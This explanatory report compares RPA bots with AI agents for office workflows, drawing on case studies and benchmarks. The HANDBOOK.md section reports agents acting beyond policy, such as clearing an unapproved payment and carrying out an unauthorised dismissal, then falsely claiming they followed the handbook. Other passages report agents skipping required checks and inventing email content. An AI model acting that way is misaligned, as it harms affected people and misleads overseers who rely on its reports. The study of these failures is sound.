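# How far AI agents reduce human intervention in workflow automation

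## Workflow automation with hand-written rules, and the work it left to people

Workflow automation is the use of software to do routine office work that people would otherwise do by hand, such as entering invoices or checking a patient's insurance cover. A workflow is a repeatable sequence of steps that turns an input into a finished piece of work. Organisations often describe a workflow in a standard operating procedure (SOP), a set of written step-by-step instructions for staff.

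When a supplier emails a company a PDF invoice, for example, a clerk reads off the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, finds the contract that covers the order, checks that the prices agree, types the figures into the accounts and passes the invoice on for payment. None of this is hard for a clerk, but every supplier has its own layout, some leave out the contract number, and occasionally the amount does not match anything the company agreed to.

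Software took over parts of such work in stages. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) traces the progression from paper forms and checklists through spreadsheets to workflow management systems, which tracked each piece of work and passed it between people and programs. Robotic process automation (RPA) works on top of all these, carrying out a workflow in existing applications by following rules that people fixed in advance. According to *Robotic process automation* (Plattfaut, Rehse and colleagues, 2024), RPA became widely popular only around 2015, although its core technique is older. More recently, developers have begun to hand the same work to agents, programs in which an AI model chooses the steps as it goes. People still had a lot to do once the rules were in place, and how much human work agents remove depends on what those remaining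 tasks were.

### How a bot encodes a workflow

An RPA program, usually called a bot, clicks, types and copies on the screen as an employee would. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes this approach as "outside-in" because the bot works through the user interfaces of existing systems, which the organisation leaves unchanged. RPA is appealing mainly because it doesn't need an application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs exchange data directly. A bot can therefore operate software that may not have an API, such as a twenty-year-old accounting package.

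To build a bot, someone first works with the clerks to map each step and branch of the process, including those the clerks now take without noticing. A developer then turns the map into rules. For example, the bot enters an invoice if its amount equals the amount in the contract, and otherwise sets it aside.

Each rule also has to identify the screen element it acts on. Screen positions are unreliable, so RPA tools commonly use a selector, which Microsoft's *Fix the selector of a UI element* defines as the address of a screen element. UiPath, a leading RPA vendor, describes the format in *About Selectors*. A selector is a short piece of code that lists the attributes of the element, such as its name and type, and those of the elements that contain it, up to the application's main window. For the invoice bot, an address might start with the accounting program, then give the window "New invoice",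 the panel "Amounts" and the field "Net total". The developer has to pick attributes whose values stay constant, because a value that changes each time the program starts will not match again.

When the bot runs, it takes the next invoice from a queue, applies the rules in order, finds each element by its selector and clicks or types. Some items will fail. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) distinguishes business exceptions (broadly, cases that do not fit the rules, such as an invoice with no contract number) from application exceptions (such as a failed login or a program that times out). It recommends that the developer program a response to each kind. For example, if item two in the queue has a business exception, the bot logs it and goes on to item three. Somebody still has to deal with item two. Plattfaut and colleagues quote a definition from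 the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, in which RPA delivers its result "with human exception management".

### Why a renamed field breaks it

If the maker of the accounting program renames "Net total" as "Amount before tax", a clerk would hardly notice, but the bot's selector no longer matches anything and the bot stops. Moving a button can also break a bot. If the button ends up in a different panel, the chain of containers in its selector is wrong, and a bot that clicks at a stored position will click whatever is now there. A developer can write a rule for any one of these changes, but nobody can list them all beforehand. Bots can also fail when the program hasn't been redesigned. UiPath's *Troubleshooting selectors* lists browser updates, unexpected pop-ups, slow applications and differences between the test machine and the live one among the reasons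 a bot may not find its target.

Those failures at least produce an error message. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on agents that operate desktop software, warns that reordered buttons or relabelled menus can also break a script silently. Plattfaut and colleagues report a case from an industry panel they convened in 2023. A company's bot copied exchange rates from a website into its accounting system. When the website changed its layout, the bot began to enter wrong figures. Finding and fixing the fault took a week because, after the step was automated, the staff had gradually lost track of how it worked.

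It is not very clear how common such trouble is or how much it costs. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) claims that organisations "very often" spend more time maintaining bots than automating further processes, but it cites two earlier publications for this and gives no figure of its own. *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?* makes the narrower claim that the maintenance burden can become high once an organisation scales up. *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a systematic literature review, found many reports of faster processing, round-the-clock availability and fewer human errors, but also complaints about costly maintenance. Plattfaut and colleagues regard RPA as mature and reliable, and a tool vendor's representative on their panel, who had a commercial interest in it, called it "a proven technology".

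These views are compatible because some screens change more often than others. A bot that works on an internal screen nobody changes may run undisturbed for a long time, while one that depends on another company's website will break whenever that company redesigns it.

### A hospital and an invoice office

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the human work around RPA bots. It draws on interviews with business leaders who had run RPA projects and describes two of those projects.

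The first was a hospital that wanted to automate parts of its billing, which includes verifying a patient's insurance, getting the insurer's authorisation in advance and processing claims. The hospital's leaders estimated that the bot took about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars to develop and deploy. This required a lot of back-and-forth with the vendor, since someone had to map each workflow by hand and code it as a set of actions that would always hold. The finished bot handled two narrow workflows, for one insurer and one department, and saved about 0.2 of a full-time post, or one working day a week. Quarterly updates to the hospital's patient record system and changes to insurers' websites broke it. Eventually the hospital had to develop a custom API for the bot, which removed much of the reason for choosing RPA. Because the hospital was short of staff, it paid the vendor to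 oversee the bot, and its own managers still reviewed the output by hand to check that it complied with the rules.

The second organisation, a large firm that sells to other businesses, wanted to automate one invoice-processing workflow. After a year of development, 5 full-time staff working with the bot did what had taken 20. The firm paid the vendor $150,000 and outside consultants another $100,000, and three full-time employees worked on connecting the bot to the firm's systems. Defining the workflow accurately was one of the main difficulties. The bot was 60% accurate on release and took six more months of work to reach 95%.

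Even then the firm kept two people on the bot full time to fix faults, add new input formats and inspect the results, and an outside company also reviewed invoices in batches. The firm did this because it estimated that a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Wornow and colleagues do not define accuracy, but if it means the share of invoices processed correctly, then 95% accuracy leaves 50 bad invoices in every thousand, down from 400 at the start. This eightfold drop in errors does not bring an eightfold drop in inspection work, because the 50 bad invoices look much like the other 950 and someone has to check far more than 50 to find them.

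Neither organisation extended RPA to further workflows, which is unsurprising for the hospital. The firm held back even though, at ordinary salaries, the fifteen posts it saved would have cost far more than $250,000 a year. (It may have saved only thirteen, as the paper does not make clear whether the two monitors were among the remaining five.) The firm was put off by the labour of getting RPA working and by its own estimate that only about half of the other workflows it had in mind could be automated with RPA at all.

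Both cases are limited as evidence because they rest on recollections and estimates from the people in charge, with no supporting logs or time sheets. The accuracy figures cover only the invoice firm. Wornow and colleagues also picked the two cases from a larger set of interviews, in a paper that goes on to propose a replacement for RPA, so they had little reason to look for satisfied RPA users. Other interviews support these accounts, though. Accounting Today's *Researchers identify key robotic process automation challenges* reports on a study in which four accounting researchers asked 26 people involved with RPA at a Fortune 500 company about RPA's drawbacks. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of that study, *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, companies often used bots as a "Band-Aid" over faults in the underlying systems.

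### Five jobs that remain

In both places, the bots took over execution, that is, reading, copying, typing and clicking. The work that stayed with people, or that came with the bots, falls into five jobs. Human intervention here means any point at which a person has to do one of these jobs for the workflow to continue.

| Job | What the person does | In the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Lays down what the work is and how it should go | Maps the steps and writes the rules for reading, matching and entering |
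| Decide | Settles cases that the rules leave open | Works out which contract applies when the invoice names none |
| Approve | Permits an action before it takes effect | Releases the payment |
| Check | Inspects results afterwards | Compares entries in the accounts with the original invoices |
| Maintain | Repairs and updates the system | Fixes selectors after a software update, adds a new supplier's layout |

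Specifying the workflow was part of the long set-up at both the hospital and the firm, and some of this work is new. A clerk can start from a rough SOP and ask a colleague about the rest, but a bot needs an explicit rule for every branch. Even more of the maintenance work is new, because moving a button on a website can break a bot but would not stop a clerk.

The decisions left to people are harder to see in the two cases, because many of them concerned work the bots did not handle. The hospital's bot dealt with only one insurer, so staff handled the rest. At the firm, contracts varied with the product, the buyer and the date of signing. The five remaining employees probably spent part of their time on contracts that fitted no rule, although the paper does not report how they divided their time.

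Checking appears throughout, from the hospital managers to the outside firm's batch reviews. It differs from approval, which comes before an action and can prevent it. Someone who checks a payment the following week can only try to get the money back. Approval hardly figures in the two case studies, but Wornow and colleagues mention it when they discuss what might follow RPA. They give a doctor's sign-off before software prescribes a drug as an example of a step where supervision may stay necessary however good the software becomes. That need comes from the stakes and from who is answerable for the action, so better screen-reading doesn't remove it.

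### From fixed rules to a loop

Wornow and colleagues trace the failures of RPA to tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people have trouble putting into words. A clerk recognises a button by sight, scrolls down when a field has moved, and closes an irrelevant pop-up without thinking about it. Nobody writes these things into an SOP, and a developer would struggle to turn them into rules. Wornow and colleagues hoped that foundation models could supply this knowledge, and they built a prototype, ECLAIR, to test the idea.

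A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it. Language models are the familiar kind. Multimodal models accept images as well as text, so they can take a screenshot as input. By itself, a foundation model only responds to what someone gives it. A developer makes it an agent by running it in a loop with tools, such as a mouse, a keyboard, a mailbox or a database. A computer-use agent is one that operates applications through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

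At each step of the loop, the surrounding software passes the model its instructions, a record of the steps so far and the current state of the screen. The model returns one action, such as a click on "New invoice". The software performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the work is complete, or a limit or a person ends the run. If the field has been renamed "Amount before tax", the model receives the new label with the rest of the screen and may well pick the right field, though no one wrote a rule for it. If the invoice has no contract number, the model might next search the contract database for the supplier's name.

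With RPA, a developer chooses each step months before the invoice arrives, whereas an agent's model chooses it during the run, based on what is on the screen. Dumas and colleagues distinguish automated from autonomous systems in roughly the same way. In their account, all of an automated system's possible decisions are defined beforehand, and an unforeseen case may force it to halt or wait for human input. Choosing steps during the run makes the work less predictable. A rule gives the same result on the same screen every time, while a model may process an invoice differently from one day to the next, which makes it harder for whoever checks the work to know what to look for.

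The two methods have also begun to mix. UiPath now offers selectors that use AI to find an element by its meaning, such as "the button that submits the form", and claims that they keep working when the button moves or its label changes. *Self-healing (preview)* describes a similar feature in Microsoft's own RPA product. The bot follows its fixed rules until it fails to find an element. Two language models then receive a screenshot of the missing element and an image of the whole desktop, and pick the most likely match so that the run can continue. A person can adjust the bot afterwards. Microsoft cautions that the models may occasionally pick an unintended element. It also says that the product's web portal does not yet show the details of these repairs, so an administrator who wants them has to change a setting and read the log files on the machine that ran the bot. If the bot clicks the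 wrong button and carries on, the error may go unnoticed until a supplier complains, whereas a broken selector without this feature stops the bot and somebody finds out.

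## How written instructions and demonstrations replace coded rules

A company can automate its invoice workflow without scripting every click. It can give an agent the standard operating procedure its clerks already use, or a recording of a clerk entering an invoice, and let the model work out the actions. Wornow and colleagues built ECLAIR, a GPT-4 prototype that splits this process into stages. They tested each stage separately, so their results show fairly precisely where an early agent went wrong.

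The 30 test workflows came from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on interactive websites. Some involved GitLab, which programmers use to manage software projects, and the rest involved Adobe Magento, which shops use to run online stores. An earlier GPT-4 agent had failed all 30. People recorded themselves completing each workflow and wrote a standard operating procedure (SOP) for it, averaging about nine steps.

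### From a recording to a click

ECLAIR first turns a recording of a workflow into written instructions. Software picked out the screenshots that coincided with clicks and keystrokes, and GPT-4 used them to write a standard operating procedure (SOP). A person then judged whether following the SOP would complete the workflow. When GPT-4 had only a description of the workflow, 60% of its SOPs passed. Screenshots raised this to 90%, and a log of every click and keystroke raised it to 93%. Even the best SOPs contained, on average, about one wrong step for every two documents, and slightly more missing steps. The 93% reflects a person's judgment, and people can often work around a wrong step, so an agent following the same SOP might do worse. A recording also captures only the cases that came up while it ran, so if every recorded invoice had a contract number, the SOP will not cover invoices without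 one.

The model then proposes the next action in words, such as "Click on the profile button". GPT-4 was right 83% of the time without an SOP and 92% with one. The test was a little easier than real use, because GPT-4 always received the correct record of earlier actions, even if its own previous suggestion had been wrong. In a live run, one wrong click can put the agent on a screen that the SOP doesn't mention.

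Next, the agent has to tie the proposed action to a particular place on the screen, which researchers call grounding. Wornow and colleagues tested this on webpages from two other datasets. Each model received a description of a button or field and had to mark it on a screenshot. GPT-4 on its own marked the right element only 5% to 7% of the time. It reached about 60% when software first numbered every element, so that it only had to pick a number. CogAgent, a smaller model trained to operate screens, reached about 70%. Small elements were usually harder to mark correctly than large ones.

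GPT-4 struggled mainly to choose between the elements, since it did about as well when an image-recognition model numbered them as when the numbers came from the page's own code. In one example, the profile button was an icon that the page's code called "svg", an image format, and the agent could not match it to the word "button".

These mistakes add up. ECLAIR completed 12 of the 30 workflows (40%) with an SOP and 5 (17%) without one. Wornow and colleagues also describe the result as an improvement from 0% to 40%, but the baseline is 0% because they picked workflows that the earlier agent could not do.

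Finally, the agent checks the result. GPT-4 compared the screens before and after an action and was fairly good at telling whether the action had taken effect. It was poor at telling whether an action was possible, for example whether a button was visible and enabled, and recognised only 36% of the cases in which an action was possible. For whole workflows, 90% of the runs that GPT-4 passed as complete were complete, and it recognised 84% of the complete runs.

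This result probably overstates how close the model is to replacing a human checker, because the incomplete runs in the test were recordings that the researchers had cut short. It is probably harder to spot an error when an agent types the wrong amount but still reaches the last screen, and the invoice firm in the earlier case study paid people to look for that kind of error. Wornow and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not monitor themselves well enough for enterprise use.

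### Tool calls in place of clicks

If an application has an API, an agent doesn't have to find the right buttons and fields on a screen. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a model uses a tool by producing a call with suitable parameters, which the surrounding software executes. To enter an invoice, the model might produce the tool name "enter_invoice" with the supplier, amount and due date. The model can still choose the wrong tool or fill in the wrong values.

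Until recently, agents were poor at choosing the right tool. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of business procedures from Amazon, found that agents called a wrong tool nearly every time when the list contained many more tools than the task needed. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), wrong tool choice accounted for only 2.5% of 648 cases in which a model had failed the same task three times in a row. The two benchmarks use different tasks and count different things, but the change is large enough to suggest real progress. According to *Claw-Eval*, failures now occur inside calls that the software accepts, when the agent passes wrong values or mishandles the results. For example, an agent could enter an invoice with last month's amount without triggering an error message.

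### What newer models do on similar tasks

The GPT-4 results are now out of date. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a rise in reported success on WebArena from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at just over 71%. These figures are for the benchmark in general, whereas ECLAIR's 40% is for 30 workflows that an earlier agent had failed, so the gap between them does not reflect progress alone. Both the models and the software around them contributed to the newer scores. The survey also recommends WebArena Verified, a corrected edition, for claims that need high confidence, because some of the original's instructions and automatic checks are faulty.

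On a newer benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agents, which ran on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 steps. The best result was 81.8% for communication tasks but only 57.1% for business operations, the category closest to invoice work. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model of that name scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of general computer use, with a simulated time of about 40 minutes per task. None of these scores measures grounding separately from planning, so they do not show whether finding the right button is still the main difficulty.

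### Writing the workflow in advance or deciding during the run

ECLAIR's model chooses each action as it goes. A model can also write the workflow once, as a program that ordinary software then runs. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches and coined the term "agentic process automation" for the result. Its goal was for agents to take over both building a workflow and making the judgements that come up while it runs.

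In ProAgent, a person describes the task in plain language and GPT-4 writes the program. Each operation in an application, such as reading a Google Sheet, becomes a Python function. Data passes between functions in JSON, a text format that gives every value a name. Python conditions and loops set the order of the steps. GPT-4 tests the functions as it writes them and signals when the workflow is finished. The program then runs as ordinary code and uses a model only if it calls one.

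When GPT-4 builds a workflow, it can include two kinds of model call. A DataAgent takes data and a written instruction, such as "write a report on these figures", and returns the result to the workflow. A ControlAgent chooses which branch the workflow takes next, using a plain-language criterion that GPT-4 wrote in advance.

Ye and colleagues demonstrated this on a spreadsheet of a company's business lines. For lines that sold to consumers, the workflow had to post the profit on the messaging service Slack. For lines that sold to other businesses, it had to email the responsible manager an analysis with suggestions. GPT-4 built a seven-step workflow, with a ControlAgent to sort the lines and a DataAgent to write the emails. The ControlAgent correctly sorted both examples printed in the paper. One email said that feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive", which the model may well have made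 up, since the paper's description of that business line mentions no feedback. Ye and colleagues present this single case as a proof of concept and report no success rate, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

The two designs behave differently when a supplier changes its form, for example by renaming "Net total" as "Amount before tax" and moving the contract number to the foot of the page. A program that looks for the words "Net total" will stop or take the wrong number, as an RPA bot would. The program is easier to fix than a bot because somebody can give the model the new form and ask for new code, but somebody still has to notice the problem and test the repair.

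If the program instead has a DataAgent that finds the net amount and the contract number, the new form will probably cause no trouble. But if the supplier now prints two net amounts, one before and one after a discount for early payment, the model has to pick one and may not pick the same one every time. A line of ordinary code that compares the amount with the contract would catch many of the wrong picks and send those invoices to a clerk. A ControlAgent used instead of that code, and told to decide whether the invoice "agrees with the contract", might let some of them through. So it makes sense to have a model read the invoice and fixed code compare the numbers.

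Established RPA and workflow platforms have changed in a similar way. Weber describes how they now offer blocks that call an agent, for instance to draft a reply to a customer or pass a message to the right person, within a sequence that people have laid out in advance. These workflows usually run unattended, and people review intermediate results only at checkpoints, if there are any.

Early models could write only short programs. In *WorkflowLLM*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4's limit at an average of about 6 actions per workflow, a figure they took from the ProAgent work. The real workflows they collected from Apple's Shortcuts app averaged about 70 actions. This comparison is two years old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

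Fixing the plan in advance seems to lower the success rate only slightly. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared two agents on all 812 WebArena tasks. The agent that decided step by step completed 38.4% of them, and the one that planned everything beforehand completed 36.3%. The second agent wrote a plan rather than a tested program, so this is only a rough guide to ProAgent's designs. If success rates are that close, a company might choose mainly by how often its forms change and whether somebody needs to inspect the steps before they run.

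### What people still write

Realistic tests of business agents require people to supply much more than a demonstration, which Wornow and colleagues hoped would eventually be the only step that needed a person. Each case in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, comes with a request, existing records, tools and an operating policy. The policy covers who is eligible, which approvals are necessary, what the agent may disclose, which actions it may take and when it must hand a case to someone else. A company that wanted an agent to process invoices would have to write a similar policy.

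| What people write | For the invoice agent | Where an RPA project kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Match each invoice to its contract before you enter it" | The bot's script |
| Tool definitions | What "find_contract" does, when to use it and what it needs | Selectors and connections to other systems |
| Permissions | The agent may enter invoices but not release payments | The bot's user account |
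| Test cases | Old invoices with their correct entries, including some that the agent should hold back | The developer's test runs |
| Business policy | "Any invoice over $5,000 needs a second signature" | A branch in the script, or only the staff handbook |

Some rules disappear. Nobody has to write down the address of the "Net total" field or update it when the field moves, which was a large part of maintaining a bot. Business rules remain, but people now write them in ordinary language. A manager can change the $5,000 limit by editing a sentence, without waiting for a developer.

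Organisations' existing SOPs are often not good enough for agents to follow. Nandi and colleagues reproduce a real patient-registration procedure in which steps 4 and 6 both require staff to verify the patient's insurance. The procedure doesn't explain how to verify it or why staff should do so twice. Clinic staff presumably know, but an agent has only the text. When the same team had a model draft SOPs for SOP-Bench, one draft included an instruction to calculate a patient's smoking risk "using preferred methodology". The instruction became usable once the model also had a list of the permitted values (never, former, current). Models can do much of the drafting, as they did for this benchmark, but domain experts still checked the data definitions, procedures and tool descriptions.

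Detailed instructions make a big difference. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave the model DeepSeek V3.2 the procedures from SOP-Bench, first in their original form and then in a stricter version that used "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY" in fixed senses, named the exact tool for each step, and spelled out thresholds and unusual cases. Success rose from 61% to 83%. Adding only the capitalised words made almost no difference, and the same was true of attaching information about the tools to the original text. Most of the gain probably came from the thresholds, the unusual cases and the matching of steps to tools. An RPA developer would also have had to ask the clerks about these.

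The stricter procedures also needed debugging. In pilot runs, Schabert and Peters found wrong tool names, faulty branches and other conflicts in four of the business areas they tested, and corrected them before the main experiment. Bugs in plain language can be hard to find because, as Weber notes, a small change in wording can substantially change what a prompt does. A person can easily miss a misleading word because it doesn't cause an error the way a misspelled selector does.

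### How well agents follow written policy

Unlike a rule in a script, which runs every time the program reaches it, a rule in a prompt is only one of many influences on the model's next action, and the model may not follow it. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) warns that agents judged correct on ordinary benchmarks may still fail in a company because they break its rules on approvals, data retention or usage quotas.

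Results from 2025 were mediocre. In *SOPBench* (2025), which is separate from Amazon's similarly named benchmark, GPT-4o passed 69% of tasks with procedural constraints in areas such as banking and healthcare, and the other models tested passed between 31% and 49%. On the first version of Amazon's benchmark, Nandi and colleagues measured average success rates of 27% and 48% for two common types of agent. Schabert and Peters cite later results of 72% for Claude 4 Opus and 63% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. However, the procedures in Amazon's benchmark are mostly a page or two long, and a company's policies can be far longer.

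*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tests agents on policies of realistic length. The benchmark has 65 tasks set in fictional companies, each with its own files, email and chat. In each task, the agent must follow an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages, adapted from real policies. The request is usually short, such as "handle today's unread emails according to the handbook". Thresholds and the names of the people in charge vary between tasks, so the agent can't rely on a policy it has seen before. Programs then check the final state of the files and accounts to see whether the agent did what it should have and left alone what it shouldn't have touched.

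When a run had to meet every criterion to pass, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of runs in July 2026, and most other leading models passed less than 25%. Many of the failures were close. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per run, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from about 22% to 46%. They point out that the missed criterion was often a control, such as an approval or an instruction to hold a case, so a run that misses only one criterion can still contain a serious error, such as an unauthorised payment.

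One of their examples resembles the invoice workflow. The handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. One $7,500 item had an approval message, but the junior analyst who had incurred the expense had posted it himself. Claude Opus 4.8 found the message and looked up the sender, but in its reasoning it mistook the analyst for the company's finance controller and cleared the item. It then wrote to the real controller to confirm that every item over $5,000 had documented approval.

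In another task, a vice-president emailed an order to dismiss an employee at once. The handbook allowed this only with written authorisation from one of two named people, and the vice-president was not one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. Another agent, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to check that a patient's laboratory result was no more than six months old before contacting the insurer. The result was one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. The agent sent the request without opening the file and reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

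In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, and it often cited the sections it had broken. Anyone checking an agent's work therefore has to look at the records, so the agent's summary saves less time than it appears to.

A company may not see the same 36% success rate. The tasks contain deliberate traps, while most invoices contain none. The agents also had instructions not to ask the user for clarification, though a company could allow them to ask. And Panavas and colleagues work at Surge AI, which makes training data and tests for AI developers and so benefits when current models appear to need more of both. Still, the grading programs are public, and in the worked examples the agents broke clear rules.

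Models are improving quickly on this test. A later leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page shows Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 52.3%, but close to half of their runs still break or miss at least one requirement.

### Putting some rules back outside the model

An agent can also reach the right answer without following the procedure. An auditor would still count that as a failure, for example if an invoice was paid correctly but never compared with its contract. When Schabert and Peters had agents vet a business customer, the agents had used none of the prescribed checks in 31% to 49% of the runs that gave correct answers, depending on the model. The stricter wording that raised DeepSeek's success may have encouraged this, since such answers rose from 0.3% to 5.1% of its correct ones across the benchmark. Schabert and Peters think the more explicit text let the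 model infer the answer without carrying out the checks.

Schabert and Peters's remedy was to hide most of the procedure from the agent. A server gives the agent one step at a time and waits for a result before releasing the next. In tests with four models and more than 15,000 runs, this reduced the share of runs that reached a correct answer without following the procedure from between 2.1% and 4.5% to 0.3% or less. It also left a record of every step. The smallest model became more accurate, but the three larger ones lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points because an agent that is given only one step cannot look ahead or make up for a mistake in the procedure. The measure of compliance was also lenient, since it required the agent to use only half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, two of the larger models did slightly worse with the server than without it.

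This arrangement again fixes the order of the steps in advance, as RPA did, and the model determines only how to carry out each one.

Panavas and colleagues recommend a narrower measure, turning the most important policies into code that checks each tool call and blocks any that break a rule. The payment tool in the invoice workflow could refuse any payment over $5,000 unless the records contain an approval from someone other than the person who requested it. A person has to write this rule exactly, much as an RPA developer would. But the rule concerns a single action and does not depend on screen layout, so a supplier's new form will not break it. Such code works only for conditions that software can test against a record. An instruction like "Query any charge that looks unreasonable" has to stay in the prompt, and the agent might not follow it.

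## Scripts and agents compared on the same workflows

The agent benchmarks described so far did not include a conventional script, so a company can't use them to decide whether to keep its RPA bot. Two studies ran a script and an agent on the same work. In both, the script was faster and made fewer mistakes. Only one measured setup time, which was much shorter for the agent.

### Fetching breast-imaging reports

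Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated a job that a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand. For each patient, she looked up the mammography and breast ultrasound exams in a laboratory's web portal and downloaded the reports as PDFs. The portal was awkward to automate because it had no button for downloading a PDF, the exam titles followed no standard, and some pre-operative letters had names similar to the reports'.

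The team wrote a script with Playwright, a library for controlling a web browser from code, and built an agent with browser-use, a library that lets a language model operate a browser. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small Google model. Both programs had to fetch the 2024 and 2025 reports of the same 69 patients, and each ran twice, a week apart. Each exam in the portal counted as one decision about whether to download it.

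| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports correctly downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

At these speeds, one round takes the script under 20 minutes and the agent about four hours. Nobody has to sit and wait for either, so the errors probably matter more than the speed. If the agent downloads a pre-operative letter by mistake, the doctor will notice when she opens it. But a missing report will go unnoticed unless someone compares the folder with the portal, which is much of the work the agent took over.

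The agent's five misses all came in the first round, when its recall (the share of wanted reports it fetched) was 93%. A week later, with the same patients and portal, recall was 100%, and Schulz and colleagues could not explain the difference. The script's errors were easier to deal with. The portal displayed each report in a frame, a page within the page, and the script sometimes picked the wrong frame because its rule favored the largest one, or read a frame that was still loading. The developers found the cause in the logs and corrected the rule, and the errors stopped.

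Schulz and colleagues give both programs a "complete download rate" of 100%, which they define as the share of registered patients for whom the program collected every expected report. The agent missed five reports, so its rate can't be 100% over both rounds, though it could be for the second round alone. Their argument that the two programs were equally reliable relies on this rate, along with perfect rates for logging in and finding patients.

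The study covers one portal and one cheap model. A stronger model might have missed fewer reports, probably at a higher price. The portal's layout also did not change during the test, so the study does not show whether the agent could adapt. Despite the word "maintenance" in the title, Schulz and colleagues did not measure how much work either program took to build or maintain.

### Three exercises for RPA developers

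Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, timed the development work. They automated three tasks in UiPath and then tried the same tasks with Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks came from a website of practice exercises for RPA developers. The data-entry task was to copy employee records from a spreadsheet into a web form. The monitoring task was to watch a fictional share price and tell the user when it fell below $70. The extraction task was to read four invoices in two layouts and save the invoice numbers, dates and totals to a file.

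| Task | Development time, UiPath / agent | Average run, UiPath / agent | Successful runs, UiPath / agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 40 min / never completed | 140 s / none | 10 of 10 / 0 of 1 |
| Monitoring | 38 min / 10 min | 54 s / 110 s | 10 of 10 / 9 of 10 |
| Document extraction | 240 min / 15 min | 20 s / 203 s | 10 of 10 / 6 of 10 |

The agent attempted data entry only once because the application kept freezing, and refreshing it wiped the agent's record of what it had done. In the extraction task, the agent sometimes opened an office program for no reason and then usually failed. Ten runs are too few to show how much less reliable the agent was. Even the gap between six and ten successes was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), although the difference in speed was.

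The development times understate the work the agent needed, because they cover only the work up to the first successful run. The UiPath bot was more or less finished by then, since it succeeded on every later run. After 15 minutes of prompting, the agent's workflow still failed four times in ten. Someone would have had to keep improving the prompt or redoing the failed runs.

The 240 minutes for UiPath may also be too high. The developer spent about an hour learning to use text recognition and another hour on a formatting mistake, and the paper is inconsistent about whether its totals include such delays. Without them, the figure might be closer to two hours. One developer also attempted each workflow only once, so another developer's times might have been quite different.

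Anthropic's tool was then a public beta, and both it and the model are now well over a year old, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. It is less clear whether the advantage in development time has grown or shrunk. Newer models may need less prompting, but the study's 15 minutes did not include writing a business policy, defining permissions or preparing test cases, which a company would need to do before letting an agent handle real invoices.

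### When the interface changes

The main argument for agents over RPA is that they adapt to change. The data-entry exercise came closest to testing this, because the form's fields move after every round. Průcha and colleagues report that the agent consistently found the right fields until it froze, while the UiPath bot completed all ten runs. The bot's developer knew that the fields would move and could presumably choose selectors that did not depend on their position. Neither study included unexpected changes, which are a harder test for a bot.

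Some newer benchmarks change websites on purpose, but they compare agents with one another, not with hand-written scripts. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, in styles ranging from the early web to the present. Small open models attempted the same tasks on every version. One Qwen model completed 20% to 28% of the tasks, depending on the version, when it read the page's code, and 3% to 21% when it worked from screenshots with numbered elements. People completed 97% on every version.

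Training can make an agent brittle in much the same way that scripts are. Ishmam and Marino trained another small Qwen model on the oldest versions of the sites, where it completed 23% of the tasks. On the versions that imitate today's web, it completed 10%, compared with 19% for the same model without the training. Training on five versions raised its success on a sixth, unfamiliar version from 23% to 30%.

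*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested agents that save procedures from earlier runs and reuse them, which puts them somewhere between a script and an ordinary agent. The tasks ran on GitLab, Magento and WordPress. The average success rate was 41% on the normal sites, 35% after changes to the layout and underlying page code, and 19% when pop-ups blocked the page. Two of the four methods used a saved procedure in fewer than a fifth of the tasks on average. Those agents mostly chose their own clicks and still did poorly with pop-ups, so the saved procedures were probably not the main problem. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so stronger models may cope better.

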